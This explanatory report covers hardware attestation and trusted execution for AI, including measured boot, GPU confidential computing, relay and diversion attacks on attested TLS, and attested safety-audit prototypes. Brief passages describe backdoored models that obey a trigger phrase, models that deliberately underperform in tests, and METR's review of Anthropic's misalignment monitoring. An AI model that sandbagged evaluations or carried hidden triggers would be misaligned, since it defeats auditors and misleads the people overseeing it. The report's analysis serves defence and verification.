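# Hardware attestation and trusted execution as shared infrastructure for AI safety and security

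## How trusted hardware works, and why it is proposed for both safety and security

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including from its administrator. Most TEEs can also provide evidence of what software they run. The chip computes a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if the software changes) of the software it loads. It signs the hash with a secret key and sends the signed report to a remote party, who checks it before trusting the machine. Engineers call the hash a measurement, the signed report a quote, and the procedure remote attestation. The technology predates its use for AI. Phones use TEEs for biometric login, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes.

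Proposals to apply the technology to AI aim at both safety and security. AI safety means that a system does no harm through its own faults, even when nobody is attacking it. AI security means that no adversary steals, alters or disables the system. These definitions follow *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which distinguishes the two by intent. Usage varies, however, and some official reports count deliberate misuse under safety. The two aims also depend on each other. Someone who steals a model can run it without its safeguards, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats security as a frequent precondition for safety.

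### Who is involved, and what a hypervisor can see

Four roles recur in these systems. The developer writes the software and, in the AI case, usually trains the model. The operator runs the machine and may have physical access to it. The user sends requests. The verifier checks a quote, and could be a server that holds decryption keys, an app on the user's phone, an auditor or a treaty inspector. One organisation can fill several roles, so an AI company with its own data centre is both developer and operator. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out similar roles for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. It separates the verifier, who appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", who acts on the result, and adds an "endorser", normally the manufacturer, who vouches for the hardware.

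TEEs matter because one physical cloud server runs many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, and the program that manages them can ordinarily access everything in them. This program, called the hypervisor, creates and schedules the virtual machines. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain why that job gives it so much access. The hypervisor controls the tables that translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into locations on the physical memory chips, so it can read or rewrite anything in that machine's memory. Whenever a virtual machine pauses, which happens constantly, the processor also saves the contents of its registers where the hypervisor can read them.

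Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not protect a model while it runs, because a processor has to work on unencrypted data. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model, sit unencrypted in memory, where anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy them. Cloud companies have traditionally relied on background checks and access logs, which restrain employees but do not remove their access.

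### Isolation and memory encryption

AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE for whole virtual machines, uses hardware to remove that access. A small security processor on the same chip starts before the main cores. It generates a new encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller through a path the hypervisor cannot access. Data is unencrypted inside the processor package and is encrypted on its way to the memory chips, so a hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets only ciphertext. The processor encrypts the saved registers in the same way.

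Encryption keeps data secret but does not stop tampering. A malicious hypervisor could save an old page of ciphertext and put it back later, or point an address at a different page. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at what address the page should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears the acceptance mark. The next read then triggers a fault, and the virtual machine should shut down. Intel's equivalent, TDX, marks protected memory with an ownership bit that any outside write clears. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) also describes an optional mode that adds a 28-bit authentication code to catch changes made directly to the memory chips.

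Neither design guarantees that the program will keep running, since the operator can always shut the machine down. The hypervisor can still observe timing and memory access patterns, an indirect leak called a side channel.

### Measured boot

Isolation alone does not let a remote party verify what the operator is running. The operator could run an altered program, or run the right one without protection, and claim otherwise. Measured boot records which software was loaded, and the operator cannot edit that record.

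A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the application. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and folds the hash into a special register by a fixed rule:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-384, which turns any input into 48 bytes, and || means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at zero. After three stages it holds

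H( H( H(0 || H(bootloader)) || H(kernel)) || H(application) ).

To keep the numbers small, this example replaces the real hash with a simple rule: multiply the old value by 31, add the component's hash, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. With a good hash function, changing one byte of the kernel produces an unrelated hash, so suppose the kernel's hash changes from 85 to 709.

| Stage | Component's hash | Register, original kernel | Register, altered kernel |
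|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 |
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 85, or 709 if altered | 893 | 520 |
| Application | 630 | 397 | 798 |

The application is the same in both columns, but the final values differ, so a verifier who expects 397 will reject 798. The bootloader recorded the altered kernel's hash before the kernel ran, and the kernel cannot erase it because software can add to the register but not reset it. With the toy arithmetic, an attacker could work out that an application with hash 229 would bring the register back to 397. SHA-384 is designed to make such a search infeasible.

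The read-only code at the bottom is the root of trust. Everyone has to accept it because nothing beneath it can measure or check it.

Products differ in how they measure software. TDX keeps one register for the firmware present when the virtual machine is created and four more that follow the rule above. AMD's security processor hashes the initial memory page by page, along with each page's address and permissions, so loading the same code in a different order gives a different result. AMD's measurement stops at launch, so it leaves out files that the system reads from disk afterwards, such as an AI model's weights. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a quote identifies a particular model only if the developer has arranged for the model file to be measured, and that not every deployment does this. One way to do it is to put the expected hash of the weights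 into the measured start-up code, which then loads only weights that match.

### The attestation key, the certificate chain and the quote

The chip signs each measurement with an attestation key so that the operator cannot forge measurements. AMD fuses secrets into each processor during manufacturing, and the security processor uses a one-way function to derive the key from those secrets and the current firmware versions. Each chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update changes the key.

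The verifier has no prior record of this chip, so it relies on a chain of certificates to link the chip to a known company. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the quote. Intel adds a step in which the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A small Intel program on that machine, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it with the attestation key. *SoK* (2025) traces the certificates for that key up to Intel's certificate authority.

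A quote typically contains:

- the measurement, or several of them;
- the versions of the firmware and of the processor's internal code;
- settings that affect security, such as whether debugging is on;
- 64 bytes that the protected software fills in for itself.

The software uses those 64 bytes to prevent two attacks. The verifier sends a fresh random number with each request, and the software includes it in the quote. Without this number, the operator could swap the software and replay an old quote. The software also creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes a hash of the public key. Without this hash, the operator could forward the request to an uncompromised machine elsewhere and return that machine's quote, while keeping the verifier connected to a compromised one. With the hash in the quote, only the machine that holds the matching private key can complete the connection. If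 the random number and the hash don't both fit, the software hashes them together.

When the verifier receives a quote, it follows the certificates up to a copy of the vendor's root certificate that it stored in advance, because one fetched over the network at that moment could be fake. It checks that the vendor has revoked none of the certificates, and then checks the signature on the quote. These checks show only that a genuine chip produced the quote. The verifier must also confirm that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, that the random number and public key are the right ones, and that the measurement matches the expected value.

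Someone has to compute that expected value beforehand by building the same software. Asad and colleagues note that the build must be identical to the last byte, and that a timestamp in one file is enough to prevent a match. A reproducible build is a process that lets anyone recreate the identical program from source code.

### From the TPM to confidential virtual machines

Remote attestation predates the products that now offer it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) traces it from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) through Intel's SGX to the attestation of entire virtual machines.

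The TPM is a security component with registers that can only accumulate measurements, as in the rule above. Other components have to send it those measurements because it cannot observe the machine itself. It also does not hide anything in main memory, so it offers attestation without isolation. Its arrival started a long public argument about who controls a computer. SGX added isolation by protecting a single program in a region of memory called an enclave, which even the operating system cannot read. But early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, which made them a poor fit for large AI models.

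SEV-SNP and TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). According to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the practical reason for the shift is that existing programs can run in a CVM without being split into trusted and untrusted parts. AMD's first version, SEV, encrypted memory. SEV-ES then added encryption of the registers, and SEV-SNP added protection against tampering. TDX still relies on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes, and its measurement registers correspond closely to those of a TPM.

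CVMs are more convenient than SGX but have a larger trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything whose failure would break the guarantee. A CVM's TCB includes an entire guest operating system, whereas with SGX it could be one program.

### Adding the GPU

AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own cores and memory that the main processor's encryption doesn't cover. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) analyzed one of these systems, an H100 GPU attached to an AMD server, as far as outsiders can. In that design, the GPU cannot protect a workload alone and needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which holds the code and data first and configures the GPU.

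Connecting the GPU to the confidential virtual machine (CVM) takes several steps. The GPU starts from firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the CVM and a processor on the GPU then perform a handshake to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive session keys. The GPU also restricts access from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned its control registers from outside, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values in normal mode and 0.02% did in confidential mode. That 0.02% amounts to 1,042 fields, and NVIDIA has not fully documented their purpose.

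Next the CVM requests an attestation report from the GPU. Each GPU has a unique identity key fused into its hardware, and a chain of five certificates links its attestation key to NVIDIA. The report holds 64 measurement records, which software in the CVM compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready. From then on, the CVM encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it inside its protected memory. Anyone listening on the connection between the two sees the data only as ciphertext.

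A remote verifier can learn about the GPU through the CVM. The CVM's measured software includes the program that checks the GPU, so a verifier who trusts that software can trust the result of the check. The verifier can also request the GPU's own report.

The H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested supported only one GPU in this mode, while the largest models need many. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer, third generation, Rubin, in which one protected domain spans 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. It also lists a "bare-metal" mode for AI companies that want a dedicated machine without a virtual machine. Outsiders know much less about how these newer systems work internally. Even for the H100, Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages.

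### One measurement, two uses

Suppose a developer rents GPU servers and builds one machine image containing the program that runs the model, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a check that the weights have a particular hash. The image starts in a CVM, with measurement M. The developer's key server receives a quote, checks that it contains the expected M, and releases the key that decrypts the weights. An auditor requests a quote from the same machine, sees that M matches an image it has reviewed, and concludes that this model is running there with this filter. Both checks rely on the same hardware, certificates and M, though the quotes may differ because each party may send its own random number.

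Gloria Z (2026) makes a commercial case for treating attestation as shared infrastructure in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Companies already have reasons to build such systems, to protect their models and to sell privacy to customers, so auditors could add their checks to systems that companies have already paid for. The security and safety uses have also been described separately. For security, Birkholz and colleagues list the release of a machine-learning model, or of its key, among their standard examples of remote attestation. For safety, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a TEE so that outsiders can check the result without seeing the weights or the test data.

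The safety and security uses can reinforce each other. If the key server releases weights only to images that contain the filter, neither an operator who removes the filter nor a thief who copies the encrypted file can run the model. The developer can still run it without the filter, because the developer has the key.

That exception matters because the adversary differs between the two uses. A developer protecting weights distrusts the operator, while an auditor checking safeguards distrusts the developer, who wrote the software and may well own the machines. The auditor also has less information, since the developer built the image and knows what M stands for, but the auditor needs the source code and a reproducible build to interpret M.

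Customers also cannot always get the protection that the hardware supports. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large services that sell access to models, do not offer TEE-protected inference through their APIs, although both companies rent out TEEs for customers' own software. Ansari (2026) complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy proposals often invoke TEEs without addressing what they would cost or which attackers they would withstand.

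### What both uses assume

Both uses depend on the assumptions that the vendor guards its keys and certifies only genuine chips, the hardware works as designed, operators install firmware patches, and nobody with physical access attacks the running machine.

Trust in attestation depends most on the vendor's keys. Gloria Z observes that whoever can certify an attestation key can produce valid quotes for any software, without owning a chip. A company protecting its weights from a cloud provider may be comfortable trusting AMD or Intel with that power, but a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty has less reason to trust the vendor, particularly if the vendor is based in the rival's country.

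Outsiders cannot easily confirm that hardware is correct. Intel publishes the source code of the module that manages TDX, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the published code. Outsiders also cannot inspect the silicon or most of NVIDIA's design.

A verifier can partly guard against compromised firmware by rejecting quotes from versions with known flaws. But this works only if the key that signs the version number stays secret. On one generation of AMD chips, researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret used to derive the attestation keys, which let them forge quotes reporting any firmware version.

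The safety and security uses differ most in who has physical access to the hardware. AMD's design assumes that the company housing the machine will not physically tamper with it, but treats the same company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI, repeats a digital-asset storage firm's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. AMD's threat model does not support that claim, and researchers have since broken current TEEs with devices attached to the memory. Locked cages, cameras and a contract with the cloud company may be enough protection for a developer who rents servers. An auditor inspecting a developer's own data centre cannot rely on such measures, because the developer controls physical access.

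## What a passed attestation proves about an AI system, and what it leaves open

Suppose a provider claims that model M answers every request to its service, and that a safety classifier C, a smaller model that detects and blocks dangerous requests, screens each request first. The provider's server sends a quote with a genuine signature, a fresh random number and the expected measurement. Concluding from that quote that the service is safe takes six inferences.

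| Inference | Evidence needed | False claim that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Vendor's certificates, revocation list, current firmware version | "A real chip signed this", when a thief signed it with a key taken from a chip |
| It loaded this binary | Measurement that matches the expected value | "The classifier is on", when an unmeasured setting turns it off |
| The binary comes from this source code | Reproducible build, or a trusted build service's signed record | "This is the published code", when a build tool inserted something extra |
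| The source code applies C to every request | Code review and testing | "C screens everything", when C reads only the start of a long request |
| The weights are M | Hash of the weights and their format | "This is M", when the program arranges the same numbers differently |
| M behaves safely | Tests and other study of M's behaviour | "M is safe", when M has a hidden backdoor |

A verifier who is 95% sure of each of the six inferences, and treats them as independent, should be only about 74% sure that all six hold. The chip's signature is evidence about the chip and the binary, and about the weights too if the binary hashes them. Verifying anything else requires reading code, rebuilding it or testing the model.

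### Whether the chip is genuine and up to date

Firmware flaws can leak attestation keys, so a valid quote can stop being trustworthy once a flaw is disclosed. If a vendor announces on Tuesday that firmware version 7 leaks keys, a quote from Monday that reports version 7 still has a correct signature. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat machines on version 7 as insecure as soon as the flaw is announced, but a verifier using last month's list of flawed versions would still accept the quote.

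A verifier may also have to trust more than the vendor says. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, examined Intel TDX and its Arm equivalent in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*. This kind of analysis models a protocol mathematically and uses software to search the model for attacks. Earlier work had modelled only the attestation protocol. When Sardar added the platform's initialisation phase, the guarantees of integrity, freshness and secrecy no longer followed from Intel's claimed trusted computing base.

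### Settings outside the measurement

A measurement is complete, in Gloria Z's sense, if it covers every component that influences how the system answers requests. Programs also take instructions from outside their code, such as feature flags, environment variables and command-line arguments. Suppose the provider's program reads a variable called SCREENING at startup and skips C if the value is "off", a switch a developer might add for debugging. If the operator sets it to "off", the binary is still identical and the measurement still matches, but C never runs.

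Gloria Z considers gaps like this perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an adversary can exploit them without attacking the chip or the hash function. They featured heavily in an outside audit of WhatsApp's AI service. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) includes a related case in its list of security advisories. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies generated by its confidential-computing software, Contrast, did not detect every substituted software image. The paper lists the flaw's severity as between 9 and 10 out of 10.

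The remedy is to include the settings in the measurement. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, puts a commitment to its configuration file in the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. A small boot program runs before anything else, enforces the file's requirements, fetches attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the report. The drawback is that any change to the settings changes the measurement, so verifiers need a new reference value each time.

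Even a complete measurement describes only the machine's state at startup. An attacker who later takes over the running kernel could replace a program, swap a shared library or edit a configuration file. Requesting a new quote every hour may not reveal these changes, because AMD's chip would sign the same launch measurement with a new random number, whether or not the kernel was still intact. TDX's extra registers can record later events, but only if uncompromised software is still running to measure them.

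To limit the tools available to an attacker, several companies' private AI designs therefore use a stripped-down operating system with no command shell, remote login or package manager. The designs must keep the kernel because the GPU driver needs one.

### From the binary to the source code

Publishing source code does not show that the running binary came from it. A reproducible build does, but the developer has to fix the exact version of every compiler, library and build script, and Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm. The usual alternative is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that it produced the binary from that source, so the auditor has to trust GitHub instead of the provider.

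Reproducible builds don't reveal malicious code in a library, because everyone who rebuilds the program gets the same malicious binary with the same hash. The auditor therefore has to examine the libraries as well as the provider's code.

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, offers an encrypted service. According to its *Remote Attestation*, the service's code is open and reproducible, and signed releases contain the expected measurements. On AMD machines, software on the customer's side accepts a release only after checking that it has an entry in a public log. The log makes it hard for a provider to prepare a special build for one customer without being noticed. Cohere acknowledges that the attested code "still has to be trustworthy", because that code can see the customer's unencrypted data.

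### Whether every request goes through the classifier

A reviewer with the right source code can look for paths that reach M without passing through C. Batch jobs, image inputs and automatic retries may each have such a path. The code can also call C every time and still fail to screen requests properly. If C reads only the first 4,000 words of a prompt, a dangerous instruction further down reaches M unexamined. A program that records C's result and then ignores it would also fit the description "applies C to every request".

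Review is harder when the provider keeps parts of the code secret, as AI companies usually do with the software that runs their largest models. Gloria Z thinks hiding the weights and the users' data need not matter much, since the reviewer can treat them as numbers that pass through known operations. Hiding the operations may make it impossible for the reviewer to reach a judgement.

A passed attestation also doesn't prove that every request to M is screened by C, because a quote covers only one virtual machine and the operator can start another without C on the same hardware. This doesn't affect a customer who checks the quote on each connection, since that customer's prompts never go to the other machine. But an auditor who wants to know that nobody gets unscreened access to M would need an account of all the provider's computing.

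### How one hash can cover two models

A file's hash identifies its bytes, but a model is more than a string of bytes. Gloria Z warns that a loosely specified scheme can give two models with very different properties the same hash, even if the hash function is sound.

Suppose a file lists a layer's four weights as 1, 2, 3, 4. A program that fills the matrix row by row gets [[1, 2], [3, 4]], which turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3). A program that fills it column by column gets [[1, 3], [2, 4]], which turns the same input into (1, 2). Both programs would report the same hash for the weights. The same ambiguity arises if the scheme hashes each layer separately and ignores the order of the layers.

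Hashing the weights too early can also miss later changes to the model. Providers often quantize a model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. If the program hashes the original file and then quantizes it, the hash does not cover the numbers that the GPU uses. The provider could also leave the main file untouched and load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. A sound scheme therefore has to cover the order, shape and number format of the weights, any adapters, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model reads. The measured code can specify some of these instead of the hash, as long as none is left out of both.

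### Why identity is not behaviour

Even if the provider has done all of this properly and the weights really are M, M may still have a backdoor. Someone could have trained it to refuse dangerous requests normally but comply with any request that contains a particular phrase. The published hash would be the hash of the backdoored model, so attestation would pass without anyone forging anything or breaking the hardware.

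A model that deliberately underperforms in tests raises the same difficulty. An auditor tests M, concludes that it can't do anything dangerous, and records its hash. The provider's server later correctly proves that it is running M, but the auditor's conclusion about M's abilities is still wrong.

People can at least read source code, but nobody can work out the joint effect of M's billions of numbers by inspecting them. Testing covers only a tiny part of M's possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. If C is a neural network, it has the same weakness, so running it on every request does not show that it recognises the dangerous ones.

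This gap matters far more for safety than for security. A developer who wants to protect M from theft needs to know which software will receive the weights, which a hash identifies, but an auditor needs to know how M will behave. The hash still helps the auditor because it prevents a provider from submitting a well-behaved model for testing and deploying a different one. Several prototypes that attest to test results rely on this, but the evidence of safety can't be better than the tests.

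### Attesting to properties instead of hashes

Trusted computing researchers encountered a version of this problem long before large language models. A quote establishes that some software has hash h. To conclude that the software has property P, the verifier also needs to know that any software with hash h has property P. In 2004 Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation, in which the verifier checks for the property regardless of which mechanism provides it.

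Someone still has to establish that the software has the property. A trusted certifier can examine the software and sign a statement that it does, in which case the verifier relies on the certifier's judgement. Alternatively, a program inside a TEE can measure the property and have the hardware sign the result. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan describes two systems that apply this second approach to AI. Laminator runs small classifiers in SGX, and PAL\*M handles language models with TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

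Both systems combine short proofs into longer arguments. One proof attests that the dataset with hash H(D) has a certain mix of demographic groups. Another attests that the model with hash H(M) was trained on the dataset with hash H(D), using a particular architecture and settings. Since H(D) appears in both, a verifier can conclude that M was trained on data with that mix, without seeing the data. Other proofs link a test score to a model and a test set, or a response to a model and a prompt.

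In practice, developers clean and reformat data before training, so the two hashes often fail to match. PAL\*M adds a proof that one dataset is the processed form of another. Datasets too big for protected memory stay on an ordinary disk, where an operator could alter a record after the program has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Because training often reads records in random order, it uses a function whose final value does not depend on their order. Such a function would not suit weights, where order matters. Checking the make-up of a dataset on disk took 68% longer with attestation, but this check is needed only once per dataset. Training took under 6% longer.

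Property attestation can therefore cover only what a program can measure, such as "M scored 92% on this test" or "M came from this dataset". It can't establish that "M never helps anyone build a weapon", because that claim concerns every possible prompt. Proof of training narrows the search for a backdoor somewhat, since people can read training data and an investigator could look there for suspicious examples. But a language model's training data is far too large to read in full. The verifier also has to trust the measuring program, which means checking its binary, settings and source code in the ways described above.

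### Whether the user is connected to the machine that attested

A user also needs to know that the machine that produced the quote is the one receiving the prompts. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* points out that a valid server identity and a valid quote are not enough if they belong to different machines.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally identifies a server by a certificate that ties its key to a name, such as the provider's web address. Attested TLS adds a quote to the connection. Sardar and co-authors analysed such designs with ProVerif, a program for formally verifying protocols, and found two attacks.

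A diversion attack sends the user's connection to a machine that the provider does not own. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, studied protocols, including one from Intel, in which the quote replaces the usual certificate. The quote shows the user that a genuine chip is running the right software, but not whose chip it is. Every user of such a protocol is therefore at risk from an attacker who has extracted the attestation key from any one machine in the world, because the attacker can redirect the user's connection to that machine and sign a quote with the expected measurement.

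*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) says that diversion works when the quote lacks a unique hardware identifier. If one were added, users would need to learn which identifiers belong to the provider, and participants in the standards discussion have also asked how they would do so. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes to prove which organisation owns the machine, and argues that diversion is a threat only if the connection ends up where physical attacks are feasible. That would reassure a customer who trusts the provider's data centre, but not an auditor who suspects the provider.

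A relay attack uses a genuine quote from the right machine and exploits how a TLS client and server agree on encryption keys. The client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, the server picks y and sends g^y, and both compute g^xy and derive the keys from it. An attacker in the middle can pick a number z and agree on g^xz with the client instead. The client could detect the switch if the quote contained a value that depended on g^xy, because the client would calculate a different value from g^xz.

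Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet started from a protocol in which they had already fixed diversion, and tested seven candidates for the value in the quote:

- the random number in the client's opening TLS message;
- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation;
- the "early exporter", a value derived at the start of the handshake;
- the server's public key;
- the attestation number combined with the early exporter;
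- the attestation number combined with the public key;
- the attestation number combined with both.

None of these depends on g^xy, and the analysis found all seven insecure against relay. The combination of attestation number and public key was the one in use at Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on several parties' private data. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain for Cocos how the attack would run:

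1. The client sends a random number, which the attacker, who controls the host, passes on to the real software in the TEE.
2. The software creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key and the random number in its quote.
3. The attacker extracts the private key from the TEE and uses it to complete a handshake with the client.
4. The client recomputes the hash, finds that it matches, and sends its data to the attacker.

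The attack depends on obtaining the private key. The Cocos developers stress that TEEs are meant to prevent key extraction, and that Cocos creates a new key for every connection, which leaves an attacker little time. But they accept that the design had no other defence if a key leaked. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker might not have to extract the key if poor randomness made it predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, although nobody has shown that it compromised an attested TLS product. A quote authenticates the public key but doesn't show how the software generated the private key or who else has a copy.

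The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists Cocos versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that this score already assumes local access and a difficult attack. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for attacks on the chips themselves, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unreliable because two serious hardware attacks in their table, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score.

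### How vendors and the IETF responded

The researchers reported the problem privately in October 2025. Cocos's developers acknowledged it in December and promised to tie its quotes more tightly to the handshake. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own vulnerable implementation that month. In September Privasys, another vendor, abandoned the affected design and began attesting after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues consider Contrast and Meta's AI service still vulnerable. An outside security firm had reviewed Meta's design without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack.

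Van Lare (2026), writing for the competing vendor Anjuna in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, draws the narrower conclusion that the fault lies in one way of connecting a quote to a network session and doesn't affect the hardware's root of trust. The relay result supports this reading because the attack uses genuine quotes. Van Lare also says that Anjuna's own architecture avoids the problem.

The SEAT working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives keys. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) argues that attestation during the handshake can't be made secure for confidential computing within those limits. The alternative is to complete an ordinary handshake first and then request a quote that contains a value derived from the connection's keys. A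 quote relayed from another connection would contain the wrong value. The verifier can also request another quote later in the connection, and a quote made after the handshake can cover facts that weren't available during it, such as the weights of a model that has since loaded.

Supporters of attestation during the handshake say it saves a network round trip. In Markus Rudy's test of Contrast, connecting and producing a quote took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD and 1,020 on Intel, and checking the Intel quote took another 340. A basic network connection to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds. An extra round trip between neighbouring machines would therefore hardly matter, but another participant, Yaroslav Rosomakho, objected that it could matter between continents.

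Attesting after an encrypted connection is set up creates a different risk, because the connection exists before anyone has checked the machine at the other end. In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation succeeds, and doubted that formal analysis would cover this. Rosomakho suggested a separate layer that holds back all application data until attestation succeeds.

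The group had not settled the matter by July 2026. A rival draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), still placed attestation inside the handshake, and Sardar and colleagues say it remains open to relay attacks. Sardar knew of no attack on the post-handshake design, but a formal proof of its security was still in progress.

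## Prototypes of attested audits, safety tests and guardrails

When an outside auditor tests an AI model, both sides have something to keep secret. The developer does not want to hand over the weights, because a thief could steal them from the auditor. The auditor does not want to hand over the test questions, because the developer could train its next model on them, and a good score would then show only that the model had memorised the answers. Usually, either the developer sends its model to the auditor anyway, or the auditor sends its questions to the developer's servers and accepts that the developer can read them.

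Some safety claims also rest on evidence that the public never sees. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but examples missing from the public report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

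Some safety claims depend only on the result of running a program on a model, such as a test that produces a score. The program can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware can sign the result. Trusted hardware can do little to verify evidence in internal documents, because people have to read and judge them.

### How an attested audit works

*Attestable Audits*, by four researchers at the University of Cambridge, covers the whole path from preparing a model to answering users. The developer has a model. The auditor has test code and test questions, which a regulator has approved. Users want to know that the model answering them is the one that the auditor tested. The audit runs as follows:

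1. A fresh TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes a quote that contains the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the quote. The developer encrypts the model for that key and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The software in the TEE decrypts and hashes everything. It runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test code and the model's code from interfering with the rest of the software.
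4. The test code outputs one overall score. The TEE signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, publishes it in a public log, and shuts down.

The audit hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, and the public sees two hashes and a score. The score must be signed too, or the operator could publish a different one. The paper's text lists the score among the signed values, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes.

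When a user later opens a session, a new TEE downloads the audit statement from the log and includes it in its own quote. The developer loads a model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match the expected one. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score. A user who receives a harmful answer can show that statement to a regulator as proof that an audited model produced it.

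Some models are too big for the TEE that runs the audit. For these, a TEE first quantizes the model and signs a statement that the quantized version came from the original. The auditor tests the quantized version, and the developer may deploy the original. *Attestable Audits* treats the quantized version's score as a valid approximation of the original's. This is a weak point, because users would be talking to a model that the audit had not tested, and a dishonest developer could try to train a model that behaves well only after quantization.

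### What the prototype cost, and what its scores show

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Nitro offered no GPU and limited memory, so they stored each weight in 4 bits and ran the model on four CPU cores. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model without a TEE, and the usual 16-bit version on a rented GPU.

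| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

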